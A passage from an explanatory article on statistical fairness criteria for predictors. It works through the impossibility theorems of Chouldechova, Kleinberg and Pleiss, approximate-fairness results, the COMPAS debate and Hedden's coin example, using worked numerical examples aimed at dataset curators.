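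In the example, the gap between the selection rates of 50% and 32% is (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18. Independence requires this gap to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the test flags sick and healthy people equally often, so a flag carries no information. The result also covers numerical scores. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that any score meeting both conditions has the same distribution among people with and without the outcome.

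*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the conflict with an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among the applicants, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of 2,000 young workers would repay on time. The bank can choose among three classifiers.

| Classifier | Selected, among those who would repay (experienced / young) | Selected, among those who would not | Selected, among everyone |
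|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

Classifier A has equal selection rates and equal error rates, but it predicts repayment no better than a lottery. Classifier B is informative and has equal error rates, but it selects a larger share of the experienced applicants. Classifier C equalises the selection rates, but young applicants who would not repay are then about two and a half times as likely to be selected as experienced applicants who would not repay.

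A plot of TPR against FPR also shows this result. The points that give a group a selection rate of 30% lie on a straight line, which is steeper when the group's base rate is lower. The lines for two groups with different base rates cross only at classifier A, where TPR and FPR are both 30%.

Government agencies often don't know the true outcomes, so they can compare only selection rates. An assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compares each group's share of the people selected by profiling with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, prove that requiring these shares to match is the same as requiring demographic parity, and recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on it. If they do, an agency that equalises selection rates will have unequal error rates unless its selection is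 no better than chance. The agency can't measure those error rates without knowing the true outcomes.

This proof requires that there be only two possible outcomes. Suppose a condition can be absent, mild or severe, and a test flags 20%, 50% and 80% of these people respectively, whatever their group. One group has 100 people at each level, and the test flags 20 + 50 + 80 = 150 of 300. Another has 100, 200 and 100, and the test flags 20 + 100 + 80 = 200 of 400. Both selection rates are 50%, so independence and separation hold together, although the test is informative and the groups differ. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso et al., 2026) gives a general condition for this, which is that the test's error rates must cancel out the difference between the groups' outcome distributions. Here the second group has a larger share of mild cases and a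 smaller share at both extremes. Having fewer people without the condition raises its selection rate, and having fewer severe cases lowers it by the same amount.

### Independence and sufficiency

For a yes/no test, sufficiency has two parts. The positive predictive value (PPV) must be the same in both groups, and so must the false omission rate (FOR), which is the share with the condition among people the test does not flag. Everyone with the condition is either flagged or not, so

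*p* = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR

A group's selection rate, PPV and FOR determine its base rate, so two groups that match on all three have the same base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore can't have equal selection rates as well as equal PPV and FOR.

A calibrated score cannot satisfy independence when the groups' base rates differ. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the average must be 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Independence would require the two averages to be equal.

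The conflict between independence and sufficiency has no exceptions, unlike the other two. A test that flags nobody meets independence but fails sufficiency, because 50% of the unflagged people in group A have the condition, compared with 20% in group B. A perfect test meets sufficiency but fails independence, because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. This conflict alone means that no predictor can satisfy every definition when base rates differ.

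### Separation and sufficiency

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity from an identity. Take a group of *N* people and let FNR be the false negative rate. The test makes *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) correct flags and *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR false alarms. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct flag. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

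(1 − *p*) × FPR ÷ [*p* × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of having the condition, differs whenever the base rates do, so the false positive rates must differ too.

The original test has a PPV of 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Suppose its developers improve it so that the PPV is 80% in both groups, and keep the false negative rate at 20%. The identity then fixes the false positive rates:

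- Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20
- Group B: (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

These are the full counts for the improved test.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Correct all-clears | 400 | 760 |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
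| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The improvement removed 120 of group B's 160 false alarms and harmed nobody, but a healthy person in group A is now four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. The developers could equalise the false positive rates at 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the identity would then require a true positive rate of 20% in group A, so the test would find only 100 of that group's 500 cases.

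Chouldechova also calculates how unequal error rates affect people when a positive prediction brings a heavier penalty. Among people without the outcome, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the heavier and lighter penalties. If a flag from the improved test meant ten days in isolation, healthy people in group A would spend an average of two days in isolation, and those in group B half a day.

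COMPAS follows the same pattern. Chouldechova found that it met predictive parity at every high-risk cut-off of 4 or more, but that its error rates were unequal at each one. Because base rates differed between the groups, COMPAS could not have had both predictive parity and equal error rates.

An imperfect test can have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in two groups with different base rates if it produces no false positives. Suppose a test flags 400 people in group A and 160 in group B, all of whom have the condition. In both groups, the PPV is 100%, the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 20%. The test still fails full sufficiency, because 17% of the unflagged people in group A and 5% of those in group B have the condition. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, when base rates differ, the only other exception is a test with no correct flags.

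### The theorem for risk scores

COMPAS and many medical tools give scores instead of yes/no answers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, study any procedure that sorts people into bins according to their recorded features and gives each bin a score, meant as the probability of the outcome. They consider three conditions:

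- **Calibration within groups.** In a bin with score *v*, a share *v* of each group's members have the outcome.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

By the theorem, a procedure can satisfy all three only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. Perfect prediction means that among people with the same recorded features, either everyone has the outcome or nobody does.

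The proof starts by adding up scores. By calibration, the scores of a group's members in any bin add up to the number of those members who have the outcome. Over all the bins, a group's scores therefore add up to its total number of cases. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. By the two balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. In the invented population, this gives two equations:

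- Group A: 500*x* + 500*y* = 500, so *x* + *y* = 1
- Group B: 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, so 4*x* + *y* = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3*x* = 0, so *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, so everyone without the condition must score 0 and everyone with it must score 1. For any base rate *p*, the equation is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Two different base rates give two different lines, which meet only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and there are many solutions.

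The same argument completes the proof that separation and sufficiency conflict for yes/no tests. If a test meets both, give each flagged person the common PPV as a score and everyone else the common FOR. These scores are calibrated and balanced, so they must be perfect. (A test that is always wrong also qualifies, since reversing its answers makes it perfect.)

The proof uses calibration only to find each group's average score. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that the proof still works under a weaker condition, in which the average score differs from the base rate by the same amount in both groups.

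Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the procedure already has the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features, so a curator can't avoid the conflict by collecting more records of the same kind. New features could help only if they made every outcome certain. The theorem applies to any method, whether a panel of judges or an algorithm.

The other exception, equal base rates, makes it possible to meet all three conditions but does not guarantee it. A procedure can then meet them by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though this does not distinguish one person from another. A more informative score may still fail, for instance if it predicts better in one group than in the other.

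### How the two theorems differ

Chouldechova worked at the same time as Kleinberg and colleagues, and people often cite their results together as "the impossibility theorem". Both results show a conflict between a form of sufficiency and a form of separation, but for different kinds of prediction. Chouldechova compares error rates for yes/no decisions, or for scores with a cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores, so their result needs no cut-off.

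Predictive parity concerns only the people above the cut-off, whereas calibration applies to every score. Chouldechova's result therefore doesn't apply to a test that raises no false alarms, but Kleinberg's still does.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose everyone above a cut-off scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and in both groups 60% of those who score 0.6 and 90% of those who score 0.9 have the outcome. In one group, 100 people score 0.6 and 200 score 0.9, so 60 + 180 = 240 of the 300 have the outcome, or 80%. In the other, 200 score 0.6 and 100 score 0.9, so 120 + 90 = 210 of the 300 have it, or 70%. The score is calibrated, but people above the cut-off are more likely to have the outcome in the first group than in the second. Calibration and predictive parity both appeared in the defence of COMPAS, but showing the first does not establish the second.

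### Keeping calibration and one balance condition

Calibration is compatible with one of the two balance conditions, but satisfying that condition as well can make the scores worse. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) start with calibrated scores and assume that nobody can improve them for the group where they are less accurate. The only way to equalise the groups is then to make the scores less informative for the other group. The best method is to choose some of that group's members at random, ignore what is known about them and give each of them the group's base rate as a score.

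For example, the improved medical test is calibrated if each person's score is the share of people in their group with the same test result who have the condition. Flagged people then score 0.8 in both groups. Unflagged people score 0.2 in group A, where 100 of the 500 unflagged people have the condition, and 0.05 in group B, where 40 of 800 do.

| Average score | Group A | Group B | Group A after withholding |
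|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| People without it | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

People with the condition score slightly higher in group A than in group B. A hospital could remove the difference by giving a random sixth of group A a score of 0.5, regardless of their test results. The scores would remain calibrated, because half of the people picked have the condition. But the average score for healthy people in group A would rise to 0.35, further from group B's 0.09.

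Sometimes even this is impossible. With the original test, people with the condition in group B have an average calibrated score of only 0.41. Ignoring all test results in group A would lower the average for people with the condition there only to 0.5, which is still above 0.41.

Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to randomly withholding information, especially in medicine or criminal justice, and conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

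### Base rates that respond, and outcomes that are numbers

All these results treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption for cases where people can change their behaviour in response to how a system will treat them. A designer could then set the rewards and penalties so that both groups end up with the same base rate, which would allow equal error rates and predictive parity together. To achieve this equality in predictions when complying with the rules is generally a greater burden for one group, the designer has to attach different stakes to the same classification, with a larger reward for that group. When neither group generally faces a greater burden, equal stakes can be enough, but they may leave incentives badly aligned.

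The conflict between calibration and balance can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, instead of a yes or no. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example in which an imperfect predictor satisfies both, even though the groups have different average outcomes. It also identifies conditions under which similar trade-offs return.

### Which criteria can be combined

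*Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examines how many of seven fairness criteria a yes/no predictor can meet at once when base rates differ. The criteria require equality across groups in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates, positive predictive values, false omission rates, accuracy, and ratios of missed cases to false alarms (treatment equality).

The seven criteria form 21 pairs, and each pair can hold together. This does not contradict the three conflicts, because each conflict involves more than two criteria. Separation and sufficiency each combine two of the seven, so independence with either one requires three criteria to hold, and separation with sufficiency requires four.

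Defrance and De Bie find that only five of the 35 sets of three criteria can hold together, and no set of four can. They call a combination maximal if no other criterion on the list can join it. The 12 maximal combinations are the five possible triples and the seven possible pairs that belong to none of those triples.

| Criteria that hold together | What makes it possible |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate | The predictor is no better than chance |
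| True positive rate, false positive rate, accuracy | It is equally accurate for people with and without the outcome |
| True positive rate, PPV, treatment equality | Any two of these imply the third |
| False positive rate, FOR, treatment equality | Any two of these imply the third |
| PPV, FOR, accuracy | Its positive and negative predictions are equally reliable |

The original medical test is an example of the second triple. It correctly classifies 80% of people with the condition and 80% of people without it, so its overall accuracy is 80% whatever the base rate. The improved test is an example of the third. In both groups, it produces one false alarm and one missed case for every four correct flags, so the ratio of missed cases to false alarms is 1.

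A test whose positive and negative results are each right 90% of the time in both groups illustrates the fifth triple. To match the base rates, it has to flag 50% of group A and 12.5% of group B. It meets sufficiency and has equal accuracy, but it finds 90% of the cases in group A and only 56% of those in group B.

Four of the seven maximal pairs combine equal selection rates with one of equal PPVs, equal FORs, equal accuracy or treatment equality. The other three are equal true positive rates with equal FORs, equal false positive rates with equal PPVs, and equal accuracy with treatment equality. A test with equal selection rates and equal PPVs could flag 200 people in each group, 160 of them correctly in each. It would miss 40 of the 200 cases in group B, but 340 of the 500 in group A. A hospital with room for 200 patients from each group might accept that, but people in group A who have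 the condition would have good reason to complain.

The total of 12 depends on what "possible" means. Defrance and De Bie call a combination possible only if, for a range of base rates, each of the four counts in both groups can still vary. This rules out combinations that need equal base rates or fix a count at one value. But it allows the first triple, which only a useless predictor can satisfy, and it excludes some useful predictors.

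For example, Defrance and De Bie classify equal selection rates, true positive rates and accuracy as an impossible set, but a test can satisfy all three. Suppose it makes 250 correct flags and 50 false alarms in group A, and 100 correct flags and 200 false alarms in group B, with 1,000 people in each group. It flags 30% of each group, finds 50% of the cases in each and classifies 70% of the people in each correctly. The set is still classified as impossible because, when the proportion of cases differs between groups, all three measures can be equal only if the true positive rate is exactly 50%. A developer is unlikely to want that rate, but the test is better than chance in both groups.

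These theorems concern only criteria that compare groups using predictions and true outcomes, so they don't cover individual or counterfactual fairness. Whether individual fairness conflicts with a group criterion depends on the measure of similarity between people. If the measure treats any two people as completely different, every model satisfies individual fairness. A stricter measure might rule out the separate cut-offs that equal selection rates often require, because those cut-offs could lead to different decisions for similar people from different groups.

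## How much can be had if near-equality is enough?

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, but few people would call a test unfair because its false positive rates were 20.0% for one group and 20.4% for another. The theorems' practical importance depends on how large the gaps have to be. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The gaps in other fairness measures then depend on the groups' base rates.

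| Base rates | Selection rates | Gap | Positive predictive values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 50% and 32% | 18 points | 80% and 50% | 30 points |
| 50% and 40% | 50% and 44% | 6 points | 80% and 73% | 7 points |
| 50% and 45% | 50% and 47% | 3 points | 80% and 77% | 3 points |
| 15% and 10% | 29% and 26% | 3 points | 41% and 31% | 11 points |

The base rates differ by five points in each of the last two rows, but the gap in predictive values is about three times as large in the last row. This is because Chouldechova's identity uses the odds of the outcome, and the odds at 15% are 59% higher than at 10%, while the odds at 50% are only 22% higher than at 45%.

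### Several criteria within five points

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners usually accept small gaps. Bell and colleagues let the false positive rate, the false negative rate and a third measure each differ between groups by up to a fixed tolerance, typically five percentage points, and work out which combinations remain possible.

With accuracy as the third measure, they obtain a formula. If γ is the tolerance and Δ the gap in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that meet the three criteria is

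4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

The formula holds because the criteria require a group's false positive and false negative rates to be within 2γ/Δ of each other. For a tolerance of five points, the share is 56% when base rates differ by 30 points and 100% when they differ by 10. These shares make the problem look easier than it is. Error rates and accuracy can match exactly across groups when the false positive and false negative rates are equal, as in the original medical test. The formula also gives every pair of error rates the same weight, whether or not a model could achieve it.

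Positive predictive value is harder to match, and Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it. They had a computer count the combinations of whole-percentage rates that satisfy the criteria. Raising the tolerance from zero to ten points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. At five points, many combinations worked when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%. More combinations also worked when predictive values were high, with 10,007 at 75% to 99% and 7,554 below 25%. The counts depend on the use of whole percentages, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

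In the invented population, where the base rates differ by 30 points, a test can still bring the two groups within five points of each other on all three measures, but it has to be very accurate. For example, it could make 375 correct flags and 42 false alarms in group A, and 160 correct flags and 28 false alarms in group B. The true positive rates would be 75% and 80%, the false positive rates 8% and 4%, and the predictive values 90% and 85%. The improved test in the previous section raised 100 false alarms in group A, so its developers would have to eliminate more than half of them.

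### Lists that exist and models that find them

Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in real data. Their five datasets cover Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school records, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and an American census survey. They combined 16 outcomes with attributes such as sex, race and education to make 32 cases. For each case, an optimisation program searched for a list of people that met all three criteria, with at most 70% of the list correct.

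For this experiment they replaced the five-point tolerance with a ratio, requiring each group's rates to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. Under the five-point tolerance, false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% would count as nearly equal, even though one is 20 times the other.

The program found a suitable list of at least one length in 29 of the 32 cases, and of every length in 15 of them. One of the three failures was the Ukrainian language exam, though its base rates were close, at 4% for female students and 11% for male students. For commuting times in the American data, base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, but the program still found suitable lists containing up to 55% of the people.

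These results show less than the paper's title suggests, because the program was given everyone's true outcome. A suitable list can exist even if no model could identify the people on it from their recorded features. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that could.

They also report that the criteria are easier to meet when a programme can select only a few people, which they attribute to the higher predictive value among a calibrated model's highest-scoring candidates. But short lists make the false negative rate a weak check. Suppose a clinic selects 25 people from group A, 20 of whom have the condition, and 40 from group B, 32 of whom have it. The predictive value is 80% and the false positive rate 1% in both groups. The false negative rates are 96% and 84%, a ratio of 0.875, so the clinic meets all three criteria. Yet someone with the condition is four times as likely to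 be found in group B (16%) as in group A (4%).

### The least unfairness an informative decision allows

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit on how closely a decision can approach independence and separation together. In each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + largest gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates

The left side measures how informative the decision is. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect test. The largest gap in error rates is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap.

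The proof extends the previous section's formula for the gap in selection rates to groups with different error rates:

gap in selection rates = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B) + *p*_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − *p*_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)

The last two terms are a weighted average of the gaps in error rates, so their size can't exceed the larger gap. Rearranging gives the limit for group B, and swapping the groups gives the limit for group A.

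For the original medical test, the gaps must total at least 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 points, and all 18 are between the two groups' selection rates. If the data allowed such precision, a test could instead select 32% of both groups by flagging 310 sick and 10 healthy people in group A. Its TPR and FPR in group A would then be 62% and 2%, each 18 points below group B's. If the base rates differed by only five points, the minimum total would be 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or three points.

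Discarding information also narrows the gaps. If the hospital cleared a random half of the patients without using the original test, TPR − FPR would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the gap in selection rates from 18 points to 9. Matsui Smola and Smola use this kind of randomisation to show that decisions can reach the limit.

In ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, the selection rates differ by 24 points and the false positive rates by 21, a total of 45. Under this limit, the conflict between independence and separation accounts for only about 3.5 of those points, because the base rates differ by 12 points and TPR − FPR is at most 0.29. If black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, the score would flag 38% of black and 35% of white defendants. The predictive values, however, would be 70% and 59%, compared with 63% and 59% now, so the main harm would be to predictive parity, the criterion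 that Northpointe defended.

### Tests on three datasets

Matsui Smola and Smola calculated the most informative decisions for Adult, COMPAS and a census survey of Californian incomes, using a separate, partly random cut-off for each group. The last column of the table is the base-rate gap multiplied by the lower of the two groups' best values, which is the most that a decision with equal error rates achieved.

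| Dataset and groups | Gap in base rates | Best TPR − FPR in the two groups | Selection-rate gap with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 19.9 points | 0.63 and 0.73 | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS, black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 0.31 and 0.37 | 4.0 points |
| Californian incomes, white and non-white people | 8.6 points | 0.64 and 0.64 | 5.5 points |

In all 30 runs, equalising the error rates left the group that was harder to predict with the highest TPR − FPR that any cut-off on the score could achieve. The other group lost about 13% of its TPR − FPR in Adult, 17% in COMPAS and 1% in the Californian data.

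On new records, the rules produced gaps 1.09 times the theoretical minimum in Adult, 1.005 times in the Californian data and 1.87 times in COMPAS. The COMPAS sample was too small to tell whether its excess over the minimum was due to chance.

The team also tested three methods designed to remove information about group membership from the features while keeping what is useful for prediction. No result exceeded the limit, but algebra guarantees this, so it is not evidence for the theorem. More usefully, most results were well short of the limit, which means the methods allowed more unfairness than their predictions required.

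COMPAS has the smallest gap in the last column because its outcomes are hard to predict, even though its base rates differ more than those in the Californian data. With a better predictor, the gaps would have to be larger.

### What calibration adds

Pleiss and colleagues prove an approximate impossibility result that seems to contradict Bell's. If a score is calibrated and comes close to equalising two different measures of error between groups with different base rates, its errors must be close to zero. How close depends on the base rates, as an equation from Matsui Smola and Smola makes clear. For a calibrated score and either group,

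gap in base rates × (*m* + *f*) = weighted average of the gaps in average scores

Here *m* is how far the average score of people with the outcome falls below 1, and *f* is the average score of people without it. The right side combines the gaps among people with and without the outcome, each weighted by the share of the other group that those people make up.

For the improved medical test, *m* and *f* are both 0.32 in group A, so the left side is 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.19. The average scores differ by 0.03 among people with the condition and 0.23 among people without it. Since 20% of group B has the condition, the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.19.

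If a hospital wanted both gaps to be at most 0.05, *m* + *f* could be no more than 0.05/0.3 ≈ 0.17, so the test would have to be almost perfect. With a base-rate gap of five percentage points, the limit would be 0.05/0.05 = 1. Every calibrated score meets that limit, because even one that gives everyone in a group the group's base rate has errors adding up to exactly 1. Pleiss's result therefore restricts scores less as the base rates get closer.

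Pleiss and colleagues also tested a weaker goal, which was to keep calibration and equalise only one measure of error. In heart-disease records, they compared middle-aged and older adults and counted missed cases three times as heavily as false alarms. The two groups' weighted error totals were already similar, so little had to change. In the Adult dataset, they equalised the average scores of high-earning men and women, but this widened the gap in average scores between lower-earning men and women.

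In COMPAS, the average scores of black and white defendants who did not reoffend could not be equalised. Even if every white defendant had been given the base rate for white defendants as a score, those who did not reoffend would have had a lower average score than black defendants who did not reoffend.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates in decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, modified the same COMPAS scores and obtained both calibration and equal error rates. They could do so because they measured error rates after applying a cut-off, whereas Pleiss and colleagues compared average scores.

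The original medical test is an example of this. In group A, its calibrated scores are 0.8 for flagged people and 0.2 for the rest. In group B, they are 0.5 and 0.06. A cut-off of 0.4 reproduces the test's decisions, which have equal error rates in the two groups. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the average score of healthy people is still 0.32 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

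Reich and Vijaykumar prove that decisions can come from a calibrated score with cut-off *c* if, in each group, the share of people who have the outcome is at least *c* among those flagged and below *c* among those not flagged. The original test meets this condition for cut-offs above 20% and up to 50%.

If a false alarm is *k* times as bad as a missed case, the best cut-off is *k*/(*k* + 1). At *k* = 1.5 the cut-off is 60%, and the original test no longer qualifies because only half of the people it flags in group B have the condition. A test with equal error rates would then need a true positive rate at least six times its false positive rate, whereas the original test's is four times. Better features make this ratio easier to reach.

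Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender who uses survey answers to predict whether people will be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. They required calibrated scores and equal true positive rates for people with more and less education, but let the false positive rates differ.

| Method | True positive rate, more / less education | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All features, highest accuracy | 80% / 66% | 0.517 |
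| All features, calibrated with equal true positive rates | 73% / 73% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features omitted, highest accuracy | 60% / 52% | 0.591 |

Equalising the true positive rates increased the lender's loss by about 3%, and also requiring calibration did not increase it further. Omitting sensitive features was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups. Curators who remove such features to make a dataset fairer risk the same result.

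The approach assumes that the designer can use group membership and knows the decision-maker's cut-off, at least to within a range. A judge who used a different cut-off could get unequal error rates from the same scores. The method also assigns some scores partly at random. Because the base rates still differ, the predictive values of the decisions also differ, as they do for the original test.

### Changing the base rates

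*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* adjusts rewards until groups' base rates are equal. This method applies to outcomes that people can choose, such as whether to obey a tax law. A favourable decision brings a reward *r*, and complying raises a person's chance of receiving it from FPR to TPR. People therefore comply if the cost of complying is no more than *r* × (TPR − FPR). A larger reward leads more people in a group to comply, which raises the group's base rate.

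Suppose the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. People with negative costs prefer to comply even without a reward, and they make up 50% of the first group and 16% of the second. If TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, the second group needs a reward 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 units larger to reach the same base rate as the first.

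Equal rewards can equalise the base rates when the distributions have different shapes. If the average costs are again 0 and 1 but the standard deviations are 2 and 1, a reward of 3.33 leads 84% of each group to comply. If the second group's average cost is −1 instead, only a negative reward equalises the base rates, and it lowers compliance from 50% and 84% to 16% in both groups, which would defeat the purpose of most rules.

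The model assumes that people know how the system will treat them and can still change what they do. That may be reasonable for future tax returns, but not for medical diagnoses or past offences. A curator working with existing records has to take their base rates as given.

### When the conflict is large

The size of the base-rate gap matters in every comparison, but greater accuracy can ease some conflicts and worsen others. The more informative a decision is, the larger the gaps between groups in selection rates or error rates must be. With a calibrated score, greater accuracy allows smaller gaps between groups in the average scores of people with the same outcome. Improving a model may therefore ease the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica while making equal selection rates harder to reconcile with equal error rates.

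When base rates are within about five points of each other and neither is close to 0% or 100%, an ordinary test can meet most group criteria to within a few points. Gaps that small may be impossible to detect. In the invented population, with 500 cases in one group and 200 in the other, the measured true positive rates could differ by six or seven points by chance even if both are really 80%.

When base rates differ by 20 or 30 points, useful but imperfect predictions usually leave gaps between groups that are too large to dismiss as rounding or sampling error. The same can happen with rare outcomes when base rates differ by only a few points, because one group's odds may be several times the other's. In those cases, allowing a five-point gap does not remove the need to choose between criteria.

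## Does the conflict show that some of the definitions are mistaken?

The theorems make fair prediction impossible only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues thought any set of risk scores could face "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias", but some of those criticisms may be wrong. For example, if fairness does not require equal false positive rates, a score can have unequal rates without being unfair.

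### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a predictor that seems plainly fair and checks which of 11 criteria it violates.

1. Everyone receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and the label on each coin gives its chance of landing heads.
2. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B.
3. The predictor has to say whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.
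4. Room A ends up with 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B ends up with 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4.
5. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 land heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the second 10 do.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
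| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Correct among predicted tails | 7/8 = 88% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Selection rate | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but the predictor violates the other ten criteria. It violates them because the coins in room B have chances closer to 50%, which makes them harder to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain the violations, since the base rates are equal. The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method could do better. Hedden concludes that the predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room, and therefore that none of the ten criteria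 is necessary for fairness.

Hedden accepts that violating a criterion can still be evidence of unfairness, and the example suggests why. If chance alone divided these 40 people into two rooms of 20, all the easier coins would end up in room A about once in 138 billion tries. One possible case is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness, but anyone who found a division this lopsided between real groups should look for a cause other than chance.

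The argument for calibration is more tentative. The example does not count against calibration, and Hedden adds that without it the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. A predictor may need to use group membership to be calibrated. For example, if the coins had no labels, but every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, only a predictor that used the room could give scores that were calibrated in each room. A curator who follows Hedden would therefore record people's groups and check calibration in each, but would not alter the data merely to equalise error rates or selection rates.

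### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that a coin's label describes only that coin. Someone can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release a defendant over and over to see how often they reoffend, so tools such as COMPAS estimate a person's risk from other people's records. A car insurer could likewise base a driver's premium on the accidents of people of the same age and sex instead of on the driver's own record. Using other people's accidents conflicts with the principle, defended by several philosophers, that we should treat people as individuals.

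Viganò and colleagues think that good enough reasons can outweigh this principle, as when a doctor uses group statistics to save a patient's life. They suggest that predictions based on other people's data might be fair only if the harm from errors is proportionate across groups, and that equalized odds might be the right test of this. They don't claim to know which criterion is right, so the objection is compatible with error-rate criteria but doesn't show that any of them is correct.

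Hedden gives a second version of the case that seems to avoid the objection. The predictor may use any features to predict any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and only the assignment to rooms has to be random. Its scores could come from other people's records. Unequal error rates between the rooms would still not show that anyone suffered because of their room.

A more serious difficulty is that rooms differ from social groups. Hedden concedes that nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and that the room does not influence the coins. The encyclopedia article *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several philosophers who think such facts matter. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Grant points out that people from poor neighbourhoods who would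 repay a loan often have trouble showing that they differ from their neighbours.

A change to the coin example shows why the source of the errors matters. Suppose both rooms have 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, but someone has smudged the labels in room B, so the predictor gives everyone there a score of 0.5. The scores are still calibrated, because 10 of the 20 coins in room B land heads. But people in room B have a reasonable complaint, since the predictor could have told their coins apart if someone had kept the labels legible. Checking calibration doesn't reveal this problem, but comparing the average scores of people who get heads does, since the average is 0.69 in room A and 0.5 in room B. Hedden could agree, since Hedden has said that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. For a curator, such a gap is a reason to collect better features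 for the group with more errors.

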